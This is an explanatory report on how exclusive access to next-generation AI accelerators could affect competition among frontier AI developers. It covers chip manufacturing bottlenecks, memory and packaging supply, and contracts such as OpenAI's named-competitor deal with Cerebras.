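# How exclusive access to next-generation AI accelerator hardware could shape the race between AI developers

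## What AI accelerators are and how developers get them

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models require. A model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator can do many thousands of the individual multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Google designs its own, called the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Vendors release accelerators in generations, each a major new design. Nvidia's recent generations are Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

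Frontier developers are the few companies that train models at or near the best capability of the day. The list usually includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Sometimes one developer can use a chip while some or all of its rivals cannot. This is called exclusive access, and the time it lasts is the exclusivity window. Whether a window of six to twelve months could change which developer leads depends partly on what developers do with chips and partly on how long chips take to reach them.

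### Training, experiments and inference

To train a model, a program feeds it text or other data, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the model's numbers slightly, and repeats. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a large model of 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing power. If a run on that many chips lasted 80 days, the same arithmetic would take one chip about 3,500 years. A frontier model is also too big to fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread both the model and the data over thousands of accelerators, which have to swap partial results at every step. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so the wiring between the chips matters almost as much as the chips themselves.

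Before a developer commits thousands of chips to a full training run, its researchers test ideas in many smaller runs. Serving the finished model to users (inference) then takes chips for as long as people use it. All this work draws on the same stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, most of the computing power it used for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs.

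Developers inside large companies also compete for chips with the rest of their own company. According to Epoch AI, Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business in 2025. Meta needs a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

A new generation of chips can therefore help a developer that never trains a model on it, because the new chips can take over inference and free older ones for experiments. But when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no power to move those chips to research.

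### Counting chips, and what chips leave out

Chips differ so much that a plain count misleads. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

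The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so each one counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. This measure compares only rated speeds and ignores memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, any of which can determine how much useful work a chip does.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. It estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, but with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, so outsiders can't be sure which of the two had more.

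A developer's AI capability depends on both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability it gets from a given amount of computing power. Doubling the number of chips has about the same effect as finding a training method that needs half the arithmetic for the same result. Because the two gains multiply, achieving both is equivalent to a fourfold increase in chips. Exclusive access to hardware directly affects only computing power, but it can indirectly affect algorithmic efficiency, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

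### From design to data center

Nvidia designs the Rubin GPU, the accelerator in its Vera Rubin generation, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. When the design is complete, Nvidia hands it over, a step called tape-out, and its partners make the masks that print the circuit onto silicon. If the first chips work, a complex design typically enters production in nine to twelve months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. A mistake found after the mask stage almost certainly requires a new set of masks, which adds months and costs tens of millions of dollars.

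Designers have to reserve production capacity well before they need it. TSMC asks each client how many wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) it will want every quarter, decides how many each will get, and then asks for payment. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reports that payment is now due about six months before manufacturing starts, and that manufacturing takes another four to six months. A designer may therefore commit a full year before it receives a chip. TSMC accepts rush orders, but charges a steep premium and doesn't guarantee them.

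Manufacturing has two main stages. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Advanced packaging, about eight weeks before shipment, then joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS. Packaging cannot begin until the memory is available, so a shortage of HBM limits how many accelerators a designer can sell, even if it has plenty of dies.

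A developer can do little with a bare accelerator. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers, which assemble the chips into racks. In November 2026, one of them, ASUS, showed its Vera Rubin rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (EconoTimes, *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks*, 2026). Each GPU carries eight stacks of HBM, so a rack needs 576. Nvidia began deliveries only a month after its first production rack, and by the start of December it was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month, according to 박's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026).

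The racks need a building with power, and getting one is often the slowest part. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the building takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States and that the average wait for electric power is four years. The biggest AI projects move faster than that average. Using satellite tracking, Epoch found that sites of a gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Either way, work on a site usually has to start before the chips that will fill it are in production. A developer that has been promised early chips gains very little if it has no powered building to put them in.

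Even when a building is ready, delivered chips sit idle while technicians install and test them. Epoch AI assumes that chips start working about six weeks to six months after the vendor sells them, but admits that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, once needed about three months for installation and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Faults in a new generation can cause longer delays. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, for months after cloud companies had received the servers. 박 reports that Nvidia now plans to ship seven Vera Rubin racks at a time in a ready-made container, which Nvidia says could cut construction on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days.

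AI developers usually do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents nearly all of its computing power, mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' chips. A developer that rents depends on two decisions to get new chips. First, the chip vendor decides how many chips each customer gets while demand exceeds supply, which is called allocation. Then a cloud company decides which of its tenants may use the chips it receives.

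Developers can also avoid the queue by renting, at least for older hardware. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which already had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs installed. Most of them were from the Hopper generation, two generations before Vera Rubin.

### Four kinds of exclusive access

The mildest kind of exclusive access is early delivery, where a vendor serves one customer before the others. Nvidia's Vera Rubin gives some idea of how this works. The first systems were reaching leading cloud companies in June 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*). In July, a journalist saw one running OpenAI's workloads in Nvidia's own laboratory (Roach, 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*). That is a limited form of early access, since a test machine provides far less computing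 power than a fleet.

The head start, if it was one, was brief. Nvidia soon expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in one quarter, a fifth of its data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. By mid-November, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from companies in this group. Early access is worth less when a vendor raises production quickly.

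A company can get sole use of an accelerator by designing one for itself, as Google and Amazon did, or by buying a vendor's entire output of one model. Sole use lasts only as long as the company prefers it to the money it could make by renting or selling the chips to others. Anthropic already rents both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

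A named-competitor clause is narrower. The vendor promises not to supply listed rivals of the buyer but can still sell the chip to everyone else. The buyer gets protection from the rivals it fears most without paying for the vendor's whole output, and the vendor keeps most of its market. Because so many developers rent chips, a listed rival might still get access through a cloud company unless the clause also covers resale and rental.

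In the last kind of exclusive access, a company books so much manufacturing capacity that little remains for others, without any supplier promising to exclude them. SemiAnalysis notes that Apple was the dominant customer on each new TSMC process for about a decade simply because it was the largest buyer. For accelerators, a company would do this by booking packaging or memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A latecomer could probably have found wafers that year, but would then have had trouble turning them into accelerators. Most of the companies that book this capacity are chip designers, so an AI developer that wants to use it against rivals must design its own chips or work through a partner that designs them.

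For all four kinds, the lead that matters is the time between the dates on which each developer has working chips, but contracts tend to specify delivery dates. Suppose one developer receives a new generation on January 1 and its rival receives it on July 1. Epoch's range for installation is about six weeks to six months. If the early developer runs into the usual trouble with a new design and needs the full six months, while the rival receives a debugged version and needs six weeks, the lead is six weeks. If the early developer needs six weeks and the rival needs six months, the lead is ten and a half months.

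## Who controls the supply of chips, packaging and memory

A company that wants to keep accelerators from a rival can try to do so through the chip designer, the foundry, the packaging firm or the memory maker. Each stage has only a few suppliers, and the scarcest part limits how many accelerators the industry can make.

### Chip designers

Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips. It took in $107.6 billion from data center customers in the three months to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Google is the biggest alternative, though it keeps many of its chips for its own use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the other designers big enough for Epoch AI to track.

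New designers do appear, but the best-known recent challenger, the American start-up Groq, ended up in Nvidia's product line. Groq designed an inference chip called the LPU, which keeps the model's numbers in memory on the processor itself and so doesn't need HBM. Each chip holds so little that a large model has to be spread over hundreds of them, but the design avoids the HBM shortage, one of the industry's worst.

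In December 2025 Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in a deal worth about $20 billion, and Groq's founder and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. Former Groq engineers have since sued the company's board, alleging that it handed Nvidia both the LPU chip and the team that built it, and withheld billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which use Groq's own technology.

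Groq described the license as non-exclusive, so another company could in principle license the same design, but it would have a harder time turning it into a product without the people who built it. An AI developer that had hoped to avoid depending on Nvidia by using LPUs now has to buy them from Nvidia or rent them from one of Nvidia's customers.

### TSMC and ASML

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon depend on TSMC to manufacture their leading accelerators. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of global foundry revenue at about 70% in mid-2025, and TSMC's share of the most advanced work is higher. Samsung and Intel also offer advanced manufacturing, but a chip designer that switches foundries has to redo much of the chip's physical design.

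Vera Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer processes (the names mark successive generations of manufacturing). Customers have booked nearly all capacity on the next process, N2, for two years, according to Culpium. A single AI company would still struggle to use up TSMC's wafers. Accelerators use only a small share of advanced logic dies, so their designers can try to outbid phone and laptop makers for more.

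TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that a new factory takes two to three years to build. The factory also needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto wafers. For the finest layers, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it sold 44 of them in 2024.

ASML has the most complete monopoly in the supply chain, but it is a poor place for an AI developer to seek exclusivity because it sells to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, whose factories serve many customers. ASML's output limits how fast all these manufacturers can expand, which hurts every developer at roughly the same time.

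### Packaging and substrates

A few buyers can fill packaging capacity much more easily, and four chip designers nearly did so in 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast that year that Nvidia would take about 60% of CoWoS wafers in 2026, Google's TPU partner Broadcom 15%, and AMD 11%.

Nvidia also uses specialist packaging companies, mainly Amkor of the United States and SPIL of Taiwan. In July 2026 it signed a multi-year agreement with Amkor worth $1.5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). Hsiao's *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (2026) reports that the deal included an advance payment for more capacity in the United States.

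The finished package sits on a substrate, a small board with many fine layers of wiring that carries power and signals between the package and the rest of the server. An accelerator can't ship without a substrate, though substrates get less attention than memory or processors. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that both companies have invested in substrates, packaging and testing.

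New substrate lines take nearly two years to complete. Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, will increase the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level under an agreement that Nvidia announced in November 2026. Nvidia expects production to start in the second half of 2027 and all the new capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2028. A packaging expansion at SPIL, which Nvidia is supporting with several billion dollars, will take until mid-2029, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026).

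### Memory

Only three companies make HBM for leading accelerators: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of HBM shipments at 62% in the second quarter of 2025, Micron's at 21% and Samsung's at 17%. Those shares predate HBM4, the version used in Vera Rubin, and may have changed a lot since.

The three companies make HBM from the same kind of wafers as the memory in phones and computers, so they can shift wafers to HBM fairly quickly. But Micron has said that HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. Each shift therefore removes more ordinary memory than it adds in HBM, and buyers of ordinary memory are also bidding for supply. A lasting increase in supply requires new factories, which take years to build.

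Nvidia has responded by buying memory far in advance. By August 2026 it had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, including through a supply agreement with SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than its revenue in any quarter so far.

OpenAI had tried something similar a year earlier, in the clearest case of an AI developer dealing directly with the memory makers. In October 2025 it announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data center program. The two companies would aim to produce 900,000 memory wafers a month. SK Hynix said this was more than double the industry's HBM capacity at the time, and press reports put it at up to 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM.

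A letter of intent normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy or sell, and the 900,000 wafers were a production target. If OpenAI had bought them all, it could have left its rivals short of memory. But SK Hynix was evidently still free to sign its large pact with Nvidia the following year, so the letters did not commit the market leader's output to OpenAI. They are weak evidence that a developer can corner the memory market, though they show that OpenAI was willing to ask for an enormous share.

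### How suppliers decide who gets scarce capacity

A customer has the best claim on capacity when it has paid for the factory. It pays before construction starts, the supplier spends the money on buildings and equipment, and the customer gets a reserved share of the output. The supplier is less likely to end up with an idle plant, and the customer doesn't have to compete for that share when the plant opens.

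Nvidia made several such deals on October 21, 2026, when it announced expansions with six suppliers. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said demand was extraordinary and capacity was the bottleneck. The deals reserve capacity at nearly every stage of Nvidia's supply chain through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). The table draws on two detailed Chinese accounts, *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* (张) and *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨, 2026).

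| Supplier | Product or service | Planned expansion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIDEN (Japan) | Substrates | Its Ono plant triples capacity, with an advance payment of several billion dollars | Output starts rising in early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Substrates | Supply from existing lines, then upgrades and a new plant | Immediately, growing to 2028 |
| Unimicron (Taiwan) | Substrates | Expansion under a reservation agreement | From the second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 |
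| Amkor (United States) | Packaging | Capacity in South Korea for interposers, the silicon layer that links processor and memory, grows by over 300% | End of 2028 |
| KYEC (Taiwan) | Testing | New American site, with $1.1 billion paid in advance | Volume production in April 2027 |
| SPIL (Taiwan) | Optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light | Capacity grows 15-fold, then doubles again | Mid-2027, then end of 2028 |

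Most of this is new capacity, and some of it might not exist without Nvidia's money, so reserving it takes less away from AMD or Google than buying up existing lines would. The Samsung Electro-Mechanics deal, however, gives Nvidia output from existing lines immediately. Unless those lines were idle, some other customer will get less. By 2028, Nvidia should have a considerable share of that company's yearly substrate capacity.

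In a long-term purchase commitment, the buyer promises to take a certain amount over several years, so the supplier can plan or borrow against the promise. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so the products it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would last more than three years.

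Nvidia will probably get through them faster, because it expects revenue to grow 75% in the fiscal year ending January 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Still, few companies could make promises on this scale. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could be left paying for parts it couldn't sell. Huang had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy was sustainable before he resigned in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

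Once Nvidia has the chips, it decides which customers get them first. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had spent a dinner begging Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for GPUs. Evidently even two of the richest people in the world could not secure enough GPUs with money alone. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier. These other customers make Nvidia less dependent on any one hyperscaler.

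Nvidia also has financial ties to the companies it supplies. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's commitments total $540 billion, including those to customers. The customer commitments make up about $150 billion of that. In October 2026, Nvidia agreed to put $3 billion into a share offering by Meta, which committed to deploying more Vera Rubin systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta* (2026). Such an investment gives Nvidia a reason to favor a customer, but it doesn't prove that Meta got chips ahead of anyone else.

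### Who owns the finished chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total (around 5 million H100-equivalents), and nearly four-fifths of that came from its own TPUs. Nvidia had supplied most of the computing power at the other four. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

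Epoch AI reaches these figures by first estimating how many chips each vendor has sold, mainly from vendors' reported revenue. It then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so it runs a simulation many times with different plausible values and reports the median. For Google's TPUs, 90% of the results fell between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

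Epoch AI's count may include chips that nobody can use yet, because vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. The count also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers took over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, they would have added only about half a percentage point to China's share. Rented computing power could matter more, but Epoch AI counts it as belonging to the cloud company that owns the chips.

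The same rule applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the chips they rent are counted under their cloud providers. The 71% is therefore the share of computing power that a few companies control, including what they rent to others. Google is in the strongest position, since it designs chips, owns more computing power than anyone else and has its own frontier developer, but it still needs packaging and HBM from the same suppliers as Nvidia.

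### Why booking a bottleneck reaches every brand

A designer can complete only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows:

finished accelerators = the smallest of (processor sets, packaging slots, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Nvidia has enough processor dies and packaging for 100,000 GPUs but only 640,000 stacks of HBM, it can finish only 80,000 until it gets more memory, and extra wafers from TSMC would not raise that number.

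Suppose the world's packaging lines can finish 100,000 accelerators a month, and AMD accounts for 10,000 of them. A developer that gets sole use of AMD's chips leaves 90,000 for everyone else. It will probably also buy fewer Nvidia chips, which its rivals can then buy. Google might be barely affected, since it has its own TPUs. If the developer instead books a third of all packaging slots, only about 67,000 accelerators a month are left for everyone else, whatever their brand. Rivals can't get around this by changing vendor or designing their own chip, because that chip needs packaging too.

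Booking capacity upstream can therefore exclude more rivals than a contract with one chip vendor. Even sole use of Nvidia's chips, which no developer has come close to getting, would leave TPUs and Trainium on the market. But the advantage depends on every brand of chip needing the same scarce input. Chips that need no HBM, such as Groq's LPU, would escape a memory shortage, so Nvidia's control of that technology matters more than the LPU's current sales suggest. Packaging is also somewhat less uniform than the example assumes, because a line that one firm sets up for its own design may need changes before another firm can use it.

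A developer that books more packaging capacity than it has processors for also pays for the unused slots. HBM is easier to store and resell, but it loses value when the next version comes out.

Nvidia, which sells to nearly all the frontier developers, has so far been the main buyer of upstream capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, its purchasing effectively denies rival designers enough capacity at TSMC and other contractors. This affects AI developers indirectly. The capacity Nvidia has reserved may limit the growth of developers that rely on TPUs or Trainium, notably Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers that use Nvidia's chips may get more of them, but their supply then depends even more on Nvidia's choices.

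### Whether new capacity will end the shortage

Suppliers plan large increases in capacity. Wallstreetcn, which published 张's account, also reported in September 2026 that TSMC was aiming for 120,000 wafers a month on its 2-nanometer process by the end of the year, and that the bank UBS had raised its forecast for CoWoS capacity and expected a big increase over 2026. Nvidia expects its testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027. 张 concludes that the supply limits on AI hardware could ease substantially in 2027 and 2028.

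The substrate shortage may ease more slowly. Nvidia plans to have 2.5 times its present capacity in three years, or about 36% growth a year, while it expects revenue to grow 75% in the next fiscal year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because newer accelerators sell for more, so revenue can grow faster than the number of chips. But unless prices or the mix of products account for much of the difference, substrates will stay in short supply. The shortage of some optical parts looks worse. Wallstreetcn reported in October 2026 that Lumentum, which makes lasers and other components for data center links, had sold out of its optical products through 2029.

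Much of the new capacity is also already committed to Nvidia. Kinsus and SPIL are expanding lines dedicated to Nvidia, so total supply could grow quickly while AMD, Google and Amazon get little of the increase. These companies would benefit if Nvidia moved its orders to the new lines and freed older ones, or if they paid for factories themselves, as AMD has started to do.

These dates matter most if the exclusivity window is short. If a company controlled scarce substrates for the first half of 2027, the October deals would add little competing supply in that time, because Unimicron's extra output begins only in the second quarter and IBIDEN's in early 2028. A rival that started paying for a new line in December 2026 might wait until late 2028 for its output, long after a window of six to twelve months had closed. By then, a company would have to book much more capacity to exclude the same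 rivals.

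## Contracts that give one developer first or sole use of a chip

A new production line can take years to yield its first chip, so a developer that wants a head start sooner can sign a contract with a company that already has chips to sell. In most of the large chip contracts of 2025 and 2026, the vendor promises the developer a certain amount of computing power by a certain date but, judging by the published terms, remains free to supply other customers. The clearest exception is OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a small American chip designer.

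### OpenAI and Cerebras

Most designers cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip about the size of a dinner plate. Its 44 gigabytes of memory sit on the same silicon as the computing cores, so data travels a shorter distance than between a GPU and its HBM, and the chip can generate a model's answers very quickly. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) gives a best-case figure of up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU systems on leading open models.

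OpenAI and Cerebras signed a term sheet just before Thanksgiving 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026). The full contract took effect on December 24. OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity. Contracts of this size usually measure capacity by the power the systems draw rather than the number of chips. Cerebras will install the capacity in stages from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI will use each stage for three or four years and can extend that to five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

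OpenAI says it had about 1.9 GW of computing power at the end of 2025. The 750 MW is about two-fifths of that, but it arrives over three years, during which OpenAI plans to grow several-fold.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported in January that the deal was worth more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. By May, the founders' letter in the prospectus put the value at more than $20 billion for the same 750 MW. The later figure is probably better because it comes from a party to the contract.

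The exclusivity came to light when Cerebras had to warn investors about risks before selling shares to the public. Its *Risk Factors* (2026) disclosed that some of its customer agreements, including OpenAI's, list the customer's rivals by name. These agreements limit how far Cerebras may support or work with those rivals, or sell them "certain products and services." Cerebras added that it could therefore lose business with major technology companies that are leaders in AI.

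This clause applies to named competitors, and its wording suggests that it is fairly broad. A ban on support and collaboration could stop Cerebras from helping a rival adapt its models to the chip, even if the rival got the hardware some other way. But the phrase "certain products and services" leaves room for exceptions.

The warning doesn't include the competitors' names or the length of the restrictions. Cerebras filed the contract as an exhibit but left out passages it treats as confidential. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the obvious guesses. If the restrictions last as long as OpenAI is using the committed capacity, they could run until 2031 or even 2033, far longer than six to twelve months, but they could also end much sooner.

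Cerebras's later sales suggest that the list leaves out at least some of OpenAI's competitors in software. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) reported new agreements with Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools and so compete with OpenAI's Codex. The list may cover only companies that train frontier models.

### What OpenAI gave and what it received

OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion, roughly twice Cerebras's 2025 revenue, to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data center construction. The loan carries 6% interest, which OpenAI waives on any part that Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware. Repayment takes three years, starting once Cerebras has delivered the first 250 MW, and the loan is due by the end of 2032 at the latest.

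In return, Cerebras gave OpenAI computing capacity and a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 33.4 million non-voting shares at $0.00001 each. Buying all of them would cost OpenAI about $334 and give it roughly 13% of the company. At the $185 a share that investors paid in Cerebras's public offering in May 2026, they would be worth $6.2 billion.

OpenAI earns the shares in stages as milestones are met. According to Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026), these include OpenAI funding the loan, OpenAI taking delivery of capacity, and either Cerebras's market value or OpenAI's payments passing set thresholds. OpenAI gets all the shares only if it buys the full 2 GW. It earned the first 4.5 million in January 2026, apparently for making the loan. At the offering price, those shares were worth about $825 million, and Cerebras still has to repay the $1 billion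 loan.

The warrant works like a discount that grows with OpenAI's purchases, so Cerebras deducts the warrant's value from revenue. OpenAI therefore does not appear to have paid extra for exclusivity. It offered a very large order and early cash to Cerebras, which got 86% of its 2025 revenue from two related customers in the United Arab Emirates.

The contract also protects OpenAI if deliveries are late. Cerebras must supply set amounts of capacity by set dates. If it fails to do so, or if its service falls short by a certain amount, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement. Unless OpenAI's own breach caused the cancellation, Cerebras might then have to repay the loan immediately, and OpenAI could take control of the loan money in Cerebras's bank account.

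These terms would probably put OpenAI ahead of other customers even without an exclusivity clause. In August 2026, Cerebras had just over 600 MW of data center capacity for all its customers, either in operation or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. That is less than it must deliver to OpenAI alone by the end of 2028. Cerebras could therefore have little left to sell even to developers the clause doesn't name.

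### How much the Cerebras clause shuts out

Cerebras is a useful supplier to control because its chips avoid the worst supply bottlenecks. The company says it doesn't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CoWoS packaging or 3-nanometer manufacturing. If an HBM shortage keeps a rival from getting enough Nvidia GPUs, that rival can't turn to Cerebras if the contract names it as a company Cerebras may not supply. The rival can still try Nvidia's Groq-based racks, which also don't use HBM.

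For now, the advantage is mostly faster responses for users. By August, Cerebras was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI expects people to do more with an AI that responds in real time. It planned to add Cerebras capacity to its inference systems in phases. Fast inference could also help research, because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt long tasks and grading the results. But the contract is for inference capacity, and nothing published shows that OpenAI has trained a frontier model on it.

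OpenAI and Cerebras have agreed to design future models and hardware together, which may give OpenAI a less visible but longer-lasting advantage. OpenAI can learn about a new Cerebras chip while it is being designed and influence what it does well. Even a rival able to buy the chip on the day it went on sale would have to adapt its models to a design made partly for OpenAI.

### Amazon's terms with Cerebras

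Amazon has its own exclusivity terms with Cerebras. In March 2026, Cerebras and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, signed a term sheet that would make AWS the first hyperscaler to install Cerebras systems in its own data centers. The term sheet included an initial lease of several years and was binding on price, exclusivity and minimum capacity, although companies often treat term sheets as statements of intent. By June they had signed a definitive agreement, according to MarketBeat (2026).

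AWS also received a much smaller warrant, for up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each. At the offering price, the full warrant was worth about $229 million. Most of it depends on AWS buying far more than the initial lease covers.

Cerebras says the terms protect AWS but doesn't explain what the exclusivity covers. The terms may keep Cerebras out of the data centers of Microsoft, Google or Oracle for a time. If so, OpenAI's clause would exclude rival developers, while Amazon's would exclude the clouds those developers rent from.

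The two sets of terms could also conflict. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power and sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, where Cerebras expects its systems to be available in the first quarter of 2027. If OpenAI's clause names Anthropic but covers only Cerebras's direct dealings, Claude might still run on Cerebras chips that Amazon has leased. If the clause also covers resale and support, Amazon couldn't use the fast hardware for one of its most important partners. The published warning is compatible with either reading.

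### Large orders without known exclusivity

OpenAI's agreement with AMD looks similar in its terms and is eight times as large. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD accelerators over several generations, starting with 1 GW of the MI450 in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets ending at $600.

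AMD and OpenAI announced no exclusivity, and AMD soon sold the same generation of chips to others. Within about a week, Oracle said it would offer 50,000 MI450 chips to its cloud customers. In February 2026, Meta, a direct rival of OpenAI, also agreed to buy 6 GW of chips, and AMD gave it a warrant for the same number of shares. Signing first may still have given OpenAI priority for deliveries.

Nvidia's plans with OpenAI changed a lot between the first announcement and the final deal. In September 2025, the companies signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt to use Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. This could have given Nvidia a reason to serve OpenAI first, because its investment would have depended on OpenAI's growth. Nvidia said at the time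 that it would keep treating every customer as a priority.

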